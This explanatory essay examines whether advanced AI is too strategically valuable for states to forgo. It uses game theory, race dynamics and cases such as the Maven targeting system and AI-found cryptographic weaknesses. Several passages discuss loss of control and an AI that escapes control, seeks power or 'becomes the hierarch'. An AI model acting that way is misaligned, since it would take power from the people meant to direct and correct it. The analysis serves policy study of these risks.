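# Is advanced AI too valuable for any state to give up, and does that make its development inevitable?

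## The argument, its premises and its origins

Many people who work on artificial intelligence or make policy about it believe that somebody will build its most advanced forms whatever the rest of the world would prefer. They argue that no state or company can comfortably leave a technology that helps its owner in war, trade and science to a rival, and that a country that bans it only changes who gets it first. The argument is more than thirty years old, and today people use it mostly against proposals to slow or halt the development of the most capable systems.

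Both sides of that dispute use four terms. Frontier AI is the most capable AI that exists or is in development at a given time. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run it, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system, and fear of it drives many of the calls for a halt.

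### From Vinge to the present

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave an early and unusually blunt version of the argument in *Technological Singularity*. He started from the statistician I. J. Good's observation in the 1960s that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Vinge called this runaway process the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

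Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it. He thought each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so great that some rival will pursue it, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He allowed that the Singularity might turn out to be impossible, since the brain might compute far more than most researchers assumed and progress in hardware might stall before machines caught up.

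Vinge's claim covers every advance in automation, which makes it harder to answer than a claim about one final machine. If each step is worth taking on its own, there may be no obvious step to refuse. He applied the same reasoning to safety measures, arguing that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less able than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He still thought people could set the initial conditions, much as a small push starts an avalanche, and that some conditions were less harmful than others.

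In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the argument to competition between the United States and China. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. A short lead could therefore become an enormous one, and Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its holder a decisive economic and military advantage. He predicted that the US government would be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

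Unlike Vinge, Aschenbrenner concludes with a recommendation. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the contest with China, he argues that the United States "must win", partly for the sake of safety, because a healthy lead would give democracies a margin for error in a volatile period. He also wants an international regime against the spread of superintelligence, but he thinks only American leadership can realistically produce one. His record as a forecaster is mixed. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay against later events and found its account of computing and energy more convincing than its account of political coalitions, though the case for racing depends on both.

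It also runs into what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions look like threats to the other. A lead that Washington regards as a margin for safety looks to Beijing like a rival nearing a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, expect states to act on such fears. They describe a form of deterrence, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI provokes preventive sabotage by its rivals. If they are right, a state that considers only the benefits of winning, and not the sabotage its bid would provoke, will overestimate the value of racing.

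The most sweeping recent version of the argument comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have more or less fixed the course of technology. They cite the many inventions that two people made independently at about the same time. Where a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, they expect every attempt to prevent it to fail. They write that any nation that declines to adopt AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". The authors have a commercial interest in this being true, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to check their evidence. Their essay closes by inviting software engineers to join the firm and "help accelerate the inevitable".

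In the same month, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, used the argument against a specific proposal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had published a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed it. Pethokoukis answered that a halt would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* as a typical statement of the view they test. They also cite AEI's main evidence, a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba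 to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

Only the last of Pethokoukis's three complaints, the one about China, concerns rivals, and it has force only if China keeps developing AI. The other two, delay and bureaucracy, would apply to a halt even if every country joined it. Pethokoukis (2026) continues that side of the case in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, which attributes calls for a permanent ban to an aversion to risk and disruption.

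Opponents of a ban make this argument. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported a similar effort in Britain. The president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, replied that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does." ITIF (2026) offered no further evidence for this claim. AEI has published more than one view on the subject. Two weeks later, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, Hal Brands treated a slower pace as possible if Washington made a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

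### The premises

These writers disagree about what should happen, but their reasoning has a common skeleton:

1. Advanced AI gives its holder a large advantage.
2. Several rivals could build it.
3. Each of them does better by building it, whatever the others do.
4. No workable agreement could change that.

Two conclusions follow: every rival that can build advanced AI does build it, and so its development is inevitable.

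The size of the advantage is a factual question, and the answer is largely a forecast. If advanced AI proves useful but not decisive, or if its benefits spread quickly to countries that did not build it, a state could let a rival go first and lose little. In a paper on international security, OpenAI, a leading developer, compares AI with the marine chronometer, the telegraph and other inventions that changed the balance of military power, but acknowledges "substantial uncertainty both in AI progress and in its geopolitical impact".

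The number of states able to build the most advanced systems is also a question of fact. If only one state could build them, or if one state controlled something all the others needed to do so, Vinge's "someone else" would not exist. That state might still go ahead for medicine or economic growth, but it could also stop without another state building them instead, so whether the world got advanced AI would depend on one government's decision.

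Premise 3 is a strategic claim about which choice serves a state best, given what others may do. The words "whatever the others do" make it a strong claim, because they make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing even though both would prefer that neither raced. If each side would rather hold back as long as the other did, the situation is a trust game. States might still race in a trust game out of suspicion, but credible reassurance could stop them.

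Critics of the argument mostly attack this premise. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter essay by the philosophers who wrote the Roussel paper, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, identifies a hidden assumption that losing control of superintelligence would harm a state less than supremacy would benefit it. A missile mainly harms the enemy, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, so a state that feared this enough would have a selfish reason to stop. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It claims that a country that seriously understood the danger would have no incentive to rush, and predicts that it would want to help enforce a treaty.

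Vinge anticipated that governments might be frightened of advanced AI and thought they would carry on regardless. He did not explain why advantage would outweigh fear. His claim looks weak for a single step that everyone knew to be fatal, but stronger for a long series of profitable steps, none of them clearly the last safe one. The KU Leuven essay concedes that nobody has precisely defined the threshold between highly capable AI and superintelligence. It treats this as a reason not to race, since a state cannot specify what it is racing towards, but the same vagueness makes it hard for a state to know where to stop. Stopping in time therefore depends largely on whether governments can agree on a recognisable line before they reach it.

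The claim that no agreement could work is an institutional claim about treaties, inspections and penalties, and it matters most when premise 3 is true. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma could still hold back if an agreement let each detect the other's cheating and penalized it heavily enough that neither would gain by racing. If such an agreement is feasible, the conclusion fails even if the first three premises are all true of a world without it.

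People who make this argument support this premise mainly with history. In 2023 AEI answered an earlier call for a pause by noting that the Soviet Union ignored the treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes a similar case from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. There were five recognised nuclear states when countries ratified it, and four more have acquired the bomb since. Both examples are relevant, but the nuclear count alone doesn't show how well the treaty worked. The treaty didn't stop the spread entirely, but more states might have built the bomb without it.

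Even if all four premises are true, the conclusions do not quite follow. The premises are about what would serve each rival's interest, while the first conclusion is about what each rival will do, so the argument also assumes that governments and companies see their interests correctly and act on them. It still depends on Vinge's "if", because competition cannot produce a machine that is impossible to build.

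### What "AI", "forgo" and "actor" can mean

Much of the argument's persuasive power comes from words that change their meaning between the premises and the conclusion.

"AI" may refer to the whole technology or only to its most advanced systems. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, remarks that the genie of AI applications is already out of the bottle, and discusses the risks of frontier models alongside those in the industries that apply AI. She is plainly right about the applications, but it does not follow that anyone has to build superintelligence. ITIF's reply to the Sanders and Casar bill conflates these two meanings when it describes a superintelligence ban as "banning advances in artificial intelligence" and lists cheaper goods and medical breakthroughs among the losses.

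In fairness, the bill invites this. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The Statement of October 2025 was narrower and, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, did not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. Some people who want to win the wider AI contest also distinguish superintelligence from ordinary AI. Beall (2025), testifying to the US Congress, urged America to "dominate" in building and spreading AI, but on superintelligence he invoked the way the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war in the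 Cuban missile crisis.

Forgoing a technology means choosing not to build or use it when one could. The choice can be permanent, temporary, or limited to one use. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, even of several years, may be necessary, but rejects the bill because he reads it as a permanent ban by one country. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and his co-authors want a still milder restraint. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes their plan for a "verified slowdown", under which companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence slowly and in the open. Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize argue mainly against the hope for a third kind of restraint, in which people would keep AI as a tool that assists workers and decline to build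 systems that replace them.

Even Barnett and colleagues, among the strongest believers in inevitability, write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They claim only that humans cannot give up a transformative technology entirely. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a delay until certain conditions are met. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that it was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". So the Mechanize thesis, even if true, would show that the Statement's request is impossible only if the conditions could never be met, since an endless delay amounts to giving the technology up. Barnett and colleagues also object that delay would postpone cures and prosperity, but that objection concerns whether delay is desirable, not whether it is possible.

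Versions of the argument differ on which "actor" will build advanced AI if others refrain. Vinge wrote only of "someone else". Aschenbrenner means states, and says that no startup can handle superintelligence. The Mechanize essay warns nations that they will fall behind and companies that they will struggle, without distinguishing between their choices. The choices differ because a government can forbid a company to continue, but no authority can forbid the governments of the United States and China. The difficulty of an agreement also depends on who the actor is. Two governments might manage to watch each other's largest data centres, but no treaty could bind every criminal group on earth. However, a criminal group threatens such a treaty only if it could assemble the compute and expertise to build frontier AI, and the fact that criminals break laws doesn't show that they could.

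## What strategic value means, and what AI is worth to a state

A state can gain from a technology in several ways, and premise 1 does not specify which of them makes advanced AI so hard to leave to others. A technology has absolute value if it benefits its holder whatever other countries have. It has positional value if it benefits its holder only because rivals lack it or have less of it. Most technologies have both. One way to separate them is to ask which benefits the holder would lose if every rival acquired the technology tomorrow, since those are the positional ones.

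A first-mover advantage is what a country gains by having a technology before others do. It may end when they catch up, or it may last, for instance if the country used its lead to win territory or tie customers to its products. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the definition given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2014. His definition requires the means to achieve "complete world domination", so merely being the richest or best-armed country would not qualify.

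A vaccine against a dangerous disease has mostly absolute value. It protects the people who receive it even if every other country has it too. In fact, it protects them slightly better then, because fewer infected travellers arrive. The first country to have it can reopen its economy earlier and win friends by sharing doses, but that country loses little when others catch up, and nobody could use the vaccine to dominate the world.

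With missile defence the positional part is much larger. If only one country could shoot down every nuclear missile fired at it, it could threaten nuclear-armed rivals without fearing retaliation, which might amount to a decisive strategic advantage. If its rivals had the same shield, everyone would be safer from missiles, but no country could use its shield to coerce the others. Rivals also look for ways around such a defence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-armed Russian torpedo that travels under water, out of reach of any missile shield. Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development.

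Electricity has enormous absolute value, because lights and motors are just as useful to a country when its neighbours have them too. It also has positional value, because in a long war an electrified country can outproduce an enemy without electricity. But no country came to dominate the world by electrifying first. The principles were public, and the gains came only as countries built power stations, redesigned factories and trained engineers.

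AI has something in common with all three, depending on whether it is used to design drugs, guide weapons or do office work. This mixture affects how much a state loses by holding back. When all rivals give up a technology together, each loses the technology's absolute value, but none falls behind. States therefore lose less by jointly giving up a mostly positional technology than its value to a sole owner would suggest.

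### What AI gives its users today

The best-known military evidence comes from the 2026 war in Iran, in which American forces used an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. The mission found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime.

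People disagree about how much AI is to blame. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, reports them as saying that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed, although its headline mentions only AI. *Explained| How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic problem to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. These accounts could all be true, since software working as designed could recommend a school because of an outdated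 record, and a person could then approve the recommendation.

According to Erfan, the military relied on the system for work that used to take human analysts hours. That speed helps an attacker only if the targets are right. The reports also don't show how much less the United States would have achieved without Maven, or how the system would perform against an opponent as strong as China. The American reaction to Minab may be better evidence of how much officers value AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to include verifying intelligence.

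The value of AI is much more clearly positional in cryptography. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, used one of its Claude models to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified form of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that no system in use was affected. But on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

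A secret method of breaking a rival's codes is valuable only until the rival learns of the flaw or changes the codes. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods they discovered, but they told the US government, and the warning has begun to erode whatever advantage the discovery gave. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. The two companies moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027. US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. Because the methods are secret, outsiders can't judge how much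 a spy agency could have gained from them.

Two companies made such discoveries at about the same time, which suggests that a lead of this kind may be short. But both are American and work in similar ways, so this is weaker evidence about how soon a foreign rival would follow. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a small version of the inevitability argument. Although the companies expect others to do the research anyway, they still think it worthwhile to limit its use. They restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models will not help people develop new attacks.

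Commercial evidence shows what companies and investors expect AI to earn. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. Alibaba plans to put more than $53 billion into its work towards superintelligence.

These are bets on future systems and customers, and they could fail. They also don't measure what a government gains from having the developer within its borders. A hospital in a country with no AI industry can buy access to an American model and get much of the same benefit. But that country's government doesn't control the supply, which would matter most in a dispute with the United States.

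### The case for a decisive advantage

None of this evidence shows AI giving a state anything close to world domination. People who expect superintelligence to do so rely on the feedback loop that Good and Aschenbrenner described, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that the loop could extend from software to chip design and then to chip manufacture. The paper quotes an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, without an agreement to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

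The leading country would then have to turn better technology into power over other countries. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists what enthusiasts expect: weapons and cyberattacks that no other state could resist, defences that even a large nuclear strike could not penetrate, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Some also expect AI to locate the submarines and mobile launchers that a rival's nuclear deterrent depends on.

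In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates two claims that advocates of racing tend to merge. The theoretical thesis is that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The practical thesis is that the United States could get that technology in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. The theoretical thesis is hard to refute because it sets no limit on how long the work takes or how advanced the technology is, but a government deciding what to do now needs to know whether the practical thesis is true.

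### How large a lead, and for how long?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a threshold of AI capability that gives a state power over everyone who has not crossed it, although advocates of racing often imagine one. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Its power over a rival would then depend on the gap between them, which is roughly the leader's rate of progress multiplied by the time the follower needs to catch up. A rival six months behind would trail by 15 levels only if the leader were gaining two and a half levels a month.

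Several things could keep the time lag short. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, making it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can train its own system on the outputs of the leader's, or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five would withstand the best-resourced states. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

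Believers in an intelligence explosion can accept all this and still argue that the rate of progress would rise faster than the lag could shrink. If AI made its own algorithms more efficient at every step, a great deal of progress might happen in six months. Better security, perhaps with AI's help, might also stop the theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that their arguments are not conclusive. The dispute depends on how quickly the returns from AI research diminish once AI does most of it, and nobody has measured that for systems of this kind.

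Even a wide gap may not be enough to secure the political outcome a state wants. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get that outcome. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with Stone Age technology and have violently resisted most attempts at contact. The island is a poor analogy because no powerful state has had a strong reason to conquer it, and he acknowledges that this matters. The wars are better evidence, but they show what a state can achieve within the moral limits it accepts. A dictatorship ready to kill on any scale would be less constrained. Mateusz also observes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s to preserve its nuclear lead, so a country might never use a large advantage in the way that advocates of racing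 imagine.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons undercut the hope that AI would let one state dominate others. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces and economy relative to its enemy's. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made one country vastly richer, that country couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. That would change only if AI made possible either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

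For a first strike to succeed, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at nearly the same moment. For example, if it had to destroy 200 weapons and had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.97 per cent chance against each weapon. It could never test the whole operation in advance, and the defender could add decoys.

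Real failures aren't independent, so an attacker using AI might disable many weapons at once with a single intrusion into a command network. Fearon answers that states can isolate these networks more strictly from the outside. He adds that the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state could evade even a perfect missile defence by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

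His argument covers only countries with nuclear forces that can survive an attack. He acknowledges that better targeting could help an aggressor take territory from a country without such forces, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious positional advantage, but well short of a decisive one.

Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better placed to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas are to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon had questioned the point of trying to define something we cannot yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that deterrence would survive. But it doesn't give a government much reason to expect victory,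 because we also don't know how the winning weapon would work, how long it would take to build, or whether the country that built the AI would be the one to use it.

### Invention or diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions how much being first matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, by spreading them through many industries. This requires a wide base of trained engineers and usually takes decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a related paper by Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of such technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

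If Ding is right, a country could build the best model in the world and gain less from it than a rival that used a slightly older one in its factories, hospitals and army. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might choose to be such a "fast follower", letting the United States reach AGI first because it expects to use the technology better. Fearon similarly argues that because new weapons need factories and trained soldiers, the largest military gains may go to the country that best reorganises its defence industry around AI.

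However, people had to learn how to use earlier technologies. An AI that could do an engineer's job might do much of the work of its own adoption, which could shorten the delay that Ding found in history. Some delay would remain as long as people still had to pour concrete, build machines and test prototypes, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Ding's account fits today's AI well. Maven could process targets very quickly, but the strike on Minab resulted from an old record that no one had corrected.

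### Useful AI and the most advanced AI

All this makes it very unlikely that any major country will give up AI as a whole. Companies, scientists and armies already depend on it, and much of its value is absolute, so a government would want it even without rivals. But a country might still be able to forgo the most advanced systems. A government deciding whether to build the next system should consider only what that system would add, not the value of AI as a whole. If Ding is right about diffusion, a country that stopped at today's frontier would still gain for years from the systems it already had.

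The distinction is hard to apply because the next system may add a great deal of value. The cryptographic weaknesses were found using unreleased models, so at least some of AI's strategic value comes from frontier models rather than ordinary products. A more capable model might also find a cure that present ones would miss, in which case people would die for lack of it if development stopped, even if every country stopped together. Frontier models and ordinary products also share chips, data centres and staff, so income from the products pays for the most advanced research.

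These objections show that restraint at the frontier would be awkward and require real sacrifice, but not that it would mean giving up the value of all AI, as a defender of inevitability suggests by pointing to how useful AI has become. Developers already separate some of the benefits from some of the dangers. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, Axios reported. The company planned to release the model broadly soon, but to give only trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. This is evidence that a company can hold back a use of a model it has already built, but not that it would hold back development.

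### Value depends on control

A superintelligence that its makers cannot direct is as useless to them as a missile that explodes in its silo. This is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main reply to the intelligence explosion argument. A person, company or state can hold a decisive strategic advantage only if it stays in control of the AI that provides it, and the rapid, incautious development that might open a decisive lead also makes loss of control more likely. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point: a state might use superintelligence to place itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

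Control is also political, because a government gains military power from an AI system only if it can direct the company that built it. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington can do this. In the cryptography case, the American government learned of the weaknesses because two companies chose to report them.

Maven is a counterexample to any strict version of the claim. The US military did not control its targeting well enough to prevent the deaths at Minab, and it kept using AI for targeting afterwards. So a partly controlled system can still have considerable value, provided its failures are limited and its owner can correct them. Minab was a catastrophe for the families there, but it did not threaten the American state. A superintelligence pursuing its own ends could, and it might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. More powerful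 systems therefore need stricter control to be valuable, and they are also the systems that promise the most strategic value.

A state might also benefit from a system it couldn't control if its rivals believed it could. Those rivals might make concessions, but they might equally resort to the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict. A state's own leaders can also wrongly believe that they control a system. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in making AI follow human intentions could leave governments complacent. A complacent government would keep treating a system as an asset after it had become a danger to that government.

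## When rivalry over a valuable technology leads to a race

In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, considered whether Britain should extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that Nicholson never mentioned a fourth possibility, that neither country would build.

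The same omission is easy to make when assessing premise 3 of the inevitability argument, which is that each rival does better by building advanced AI whatever the others do. People who assume the rival will build it tend to ask only whether it is better to build it too. Testing the premise fairly also requires asking whether either side would want to build it if the other held back.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

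The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each will spend less time in prison if he informs on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, they will serve longer than if both keep quiet. In a technology race of this kind, each state's first choice is to race alone, its second is for both to pause, its third is for both to race, and its last is to pause while its rival races.

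The trust game, or stag hunt, comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, so nobody gains by leaving if the others stay. The preferences differ from those in the prisoner's dilemma only in that each side prefers joint restraint to racing alone. But as Jervis explains, a hunter may still desert because he thinks another hunter has misunderstood the plan, lacks self-control or doubts somebody else in the group. Voicing this suspicion makes the others more likely to desert too.

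The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the two games that fits premise 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, but they reject that case, mainly because they think its advocates have the payoffs wrong.

### A worked example

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates of the real stakes. The example takes its symbols and one of its risk figures from the model by Roussel and colleagues and simplifies the rest.

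Two equally capable states, A and B, each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means holding back until the work is safe, so one of them still wins eventually if both pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, the positional part of the technology's value. The loser gets nothing if W is 1 and 0.6 if W is 0.4. When both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is the average of 1 and 1 − W, or 1 − W/2. If only one state races, it is certain to win.

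Racing may also cause a catastrophe, such as loss of control. The probability is 10 per cent if one state races and 15 per cent if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each state C, on the same scale as the prize, so C = 4 means a loss four times as large as the gain from winning. A lone racer therefore has a 90 per cent chance of enjoying its victory and a 10 per cent chance of losing C. In this table, A's payoff comes first in each cell:

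| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 1 − W/2, 1 − W/2 | 0.9(1 − W) − 0.1C, 0.9 − 0.1C |
| **A races** | 0.9 − 0.1C, 0.9(1 − W) − 0.1C | 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C for each |

If A expects B to pause, A does better by racing when 0.9 − 0.1C > 1 − W/2, which simplifies to C < 5W − 1.

If A expects B to race, A should race too when 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C is more than 0.9(1 − W) − 0.1C. That simplifies to 0.05C < 0.475W − 0.05, or C < 9.5W − 1.

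When the winner takes everything (W = 1), the two thresholds are 4 and 8.5. Below 4, racing is best whatever the rival does, and since both states would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 4 and 8.5, each state's best choice is to match the other, which is a trust game. Above 8.5, pausing is best even against a racer, because joining in would add more danger than the chance of winning is worth. With W = 0.4 the thresholds fall to 1 and 2.8. The next table gives A's payoffs for some sample values:

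| W | C | Both pause | A races alone | B races alone | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.125 | Race |
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.475 | Match B |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | −1.075 | Pause |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.38 | Match B |

A catastrophe is equally bad in the top and bottom rows. The states race in one and could stop in the other only because the loser's outcome differs. If W were 0, the technology would still be worth 1 to each state, but both thresholds would be −1 and neither state would ever have a reason to race. So no matter how valuable a technology is, it need not start a race. Whether the states race depends on how much the loser loses, how large the shared danger is compared with the prize, and how much risk a second racer adds.

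The probability of catastrophe matters as much as its severity. If the risks were 1 and 1.5 per cent instead of 10 and 15, the thresholds for W = 1 would rise to 49 and 98.5. Two governments could agree that losing control of a superintelligence would be twenty times as bad as winning would be good, yet one could still want to race because it thought the danger was remote.

### If a second racer adds no risk

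The 15 per cent figure assumes that two racers are more dangerous than one. If the risk is instead 10 per cent whether one state races or both do, then when B is racing, A gets 0.9(1 − W) − 0.1C by pausing and 0.9(1 − W/2) − 0.1C by racing. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so A gains 0.45W by racing, however bad the catastrophe would be. But if B pauses, A still prefers to pause once C exceeds 5W − 1. For every value of C above that point, the states are in a trust game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does.

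Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares such a race to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is as flammable as they fear, a candle in either flat would burn the whole place down. If one tenant already lights candles, the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks it would be crazy for both to end up lighting candles, but suggests habit could lead them to it if they had always lit tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only large ones.

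Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses similar arithmetic to reach the bleaker conclusion that even an enormous shared catastrophe would not deter states already in a race. That follows only if each state takes its rival's racing as given, as Nicholson did with the Russian railway. In the example, the same states would stop if each expected the other to stop.

A second racer could also add a lot of risk, for instance if competition made both sides skip their safety tests. Suppose one racer brings a 10 per cent risk and two bring 30 per cent. With W = 1 and C = 3, A would race if B paused (0.6 against 0.5) but pause if B raced (−0.3 against −0.55). Game theorists call this Chicken. Each side wants to be the only racer, so each tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Jervis lists tactics for this, including binding commitments and pretending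 not to understand the situation.

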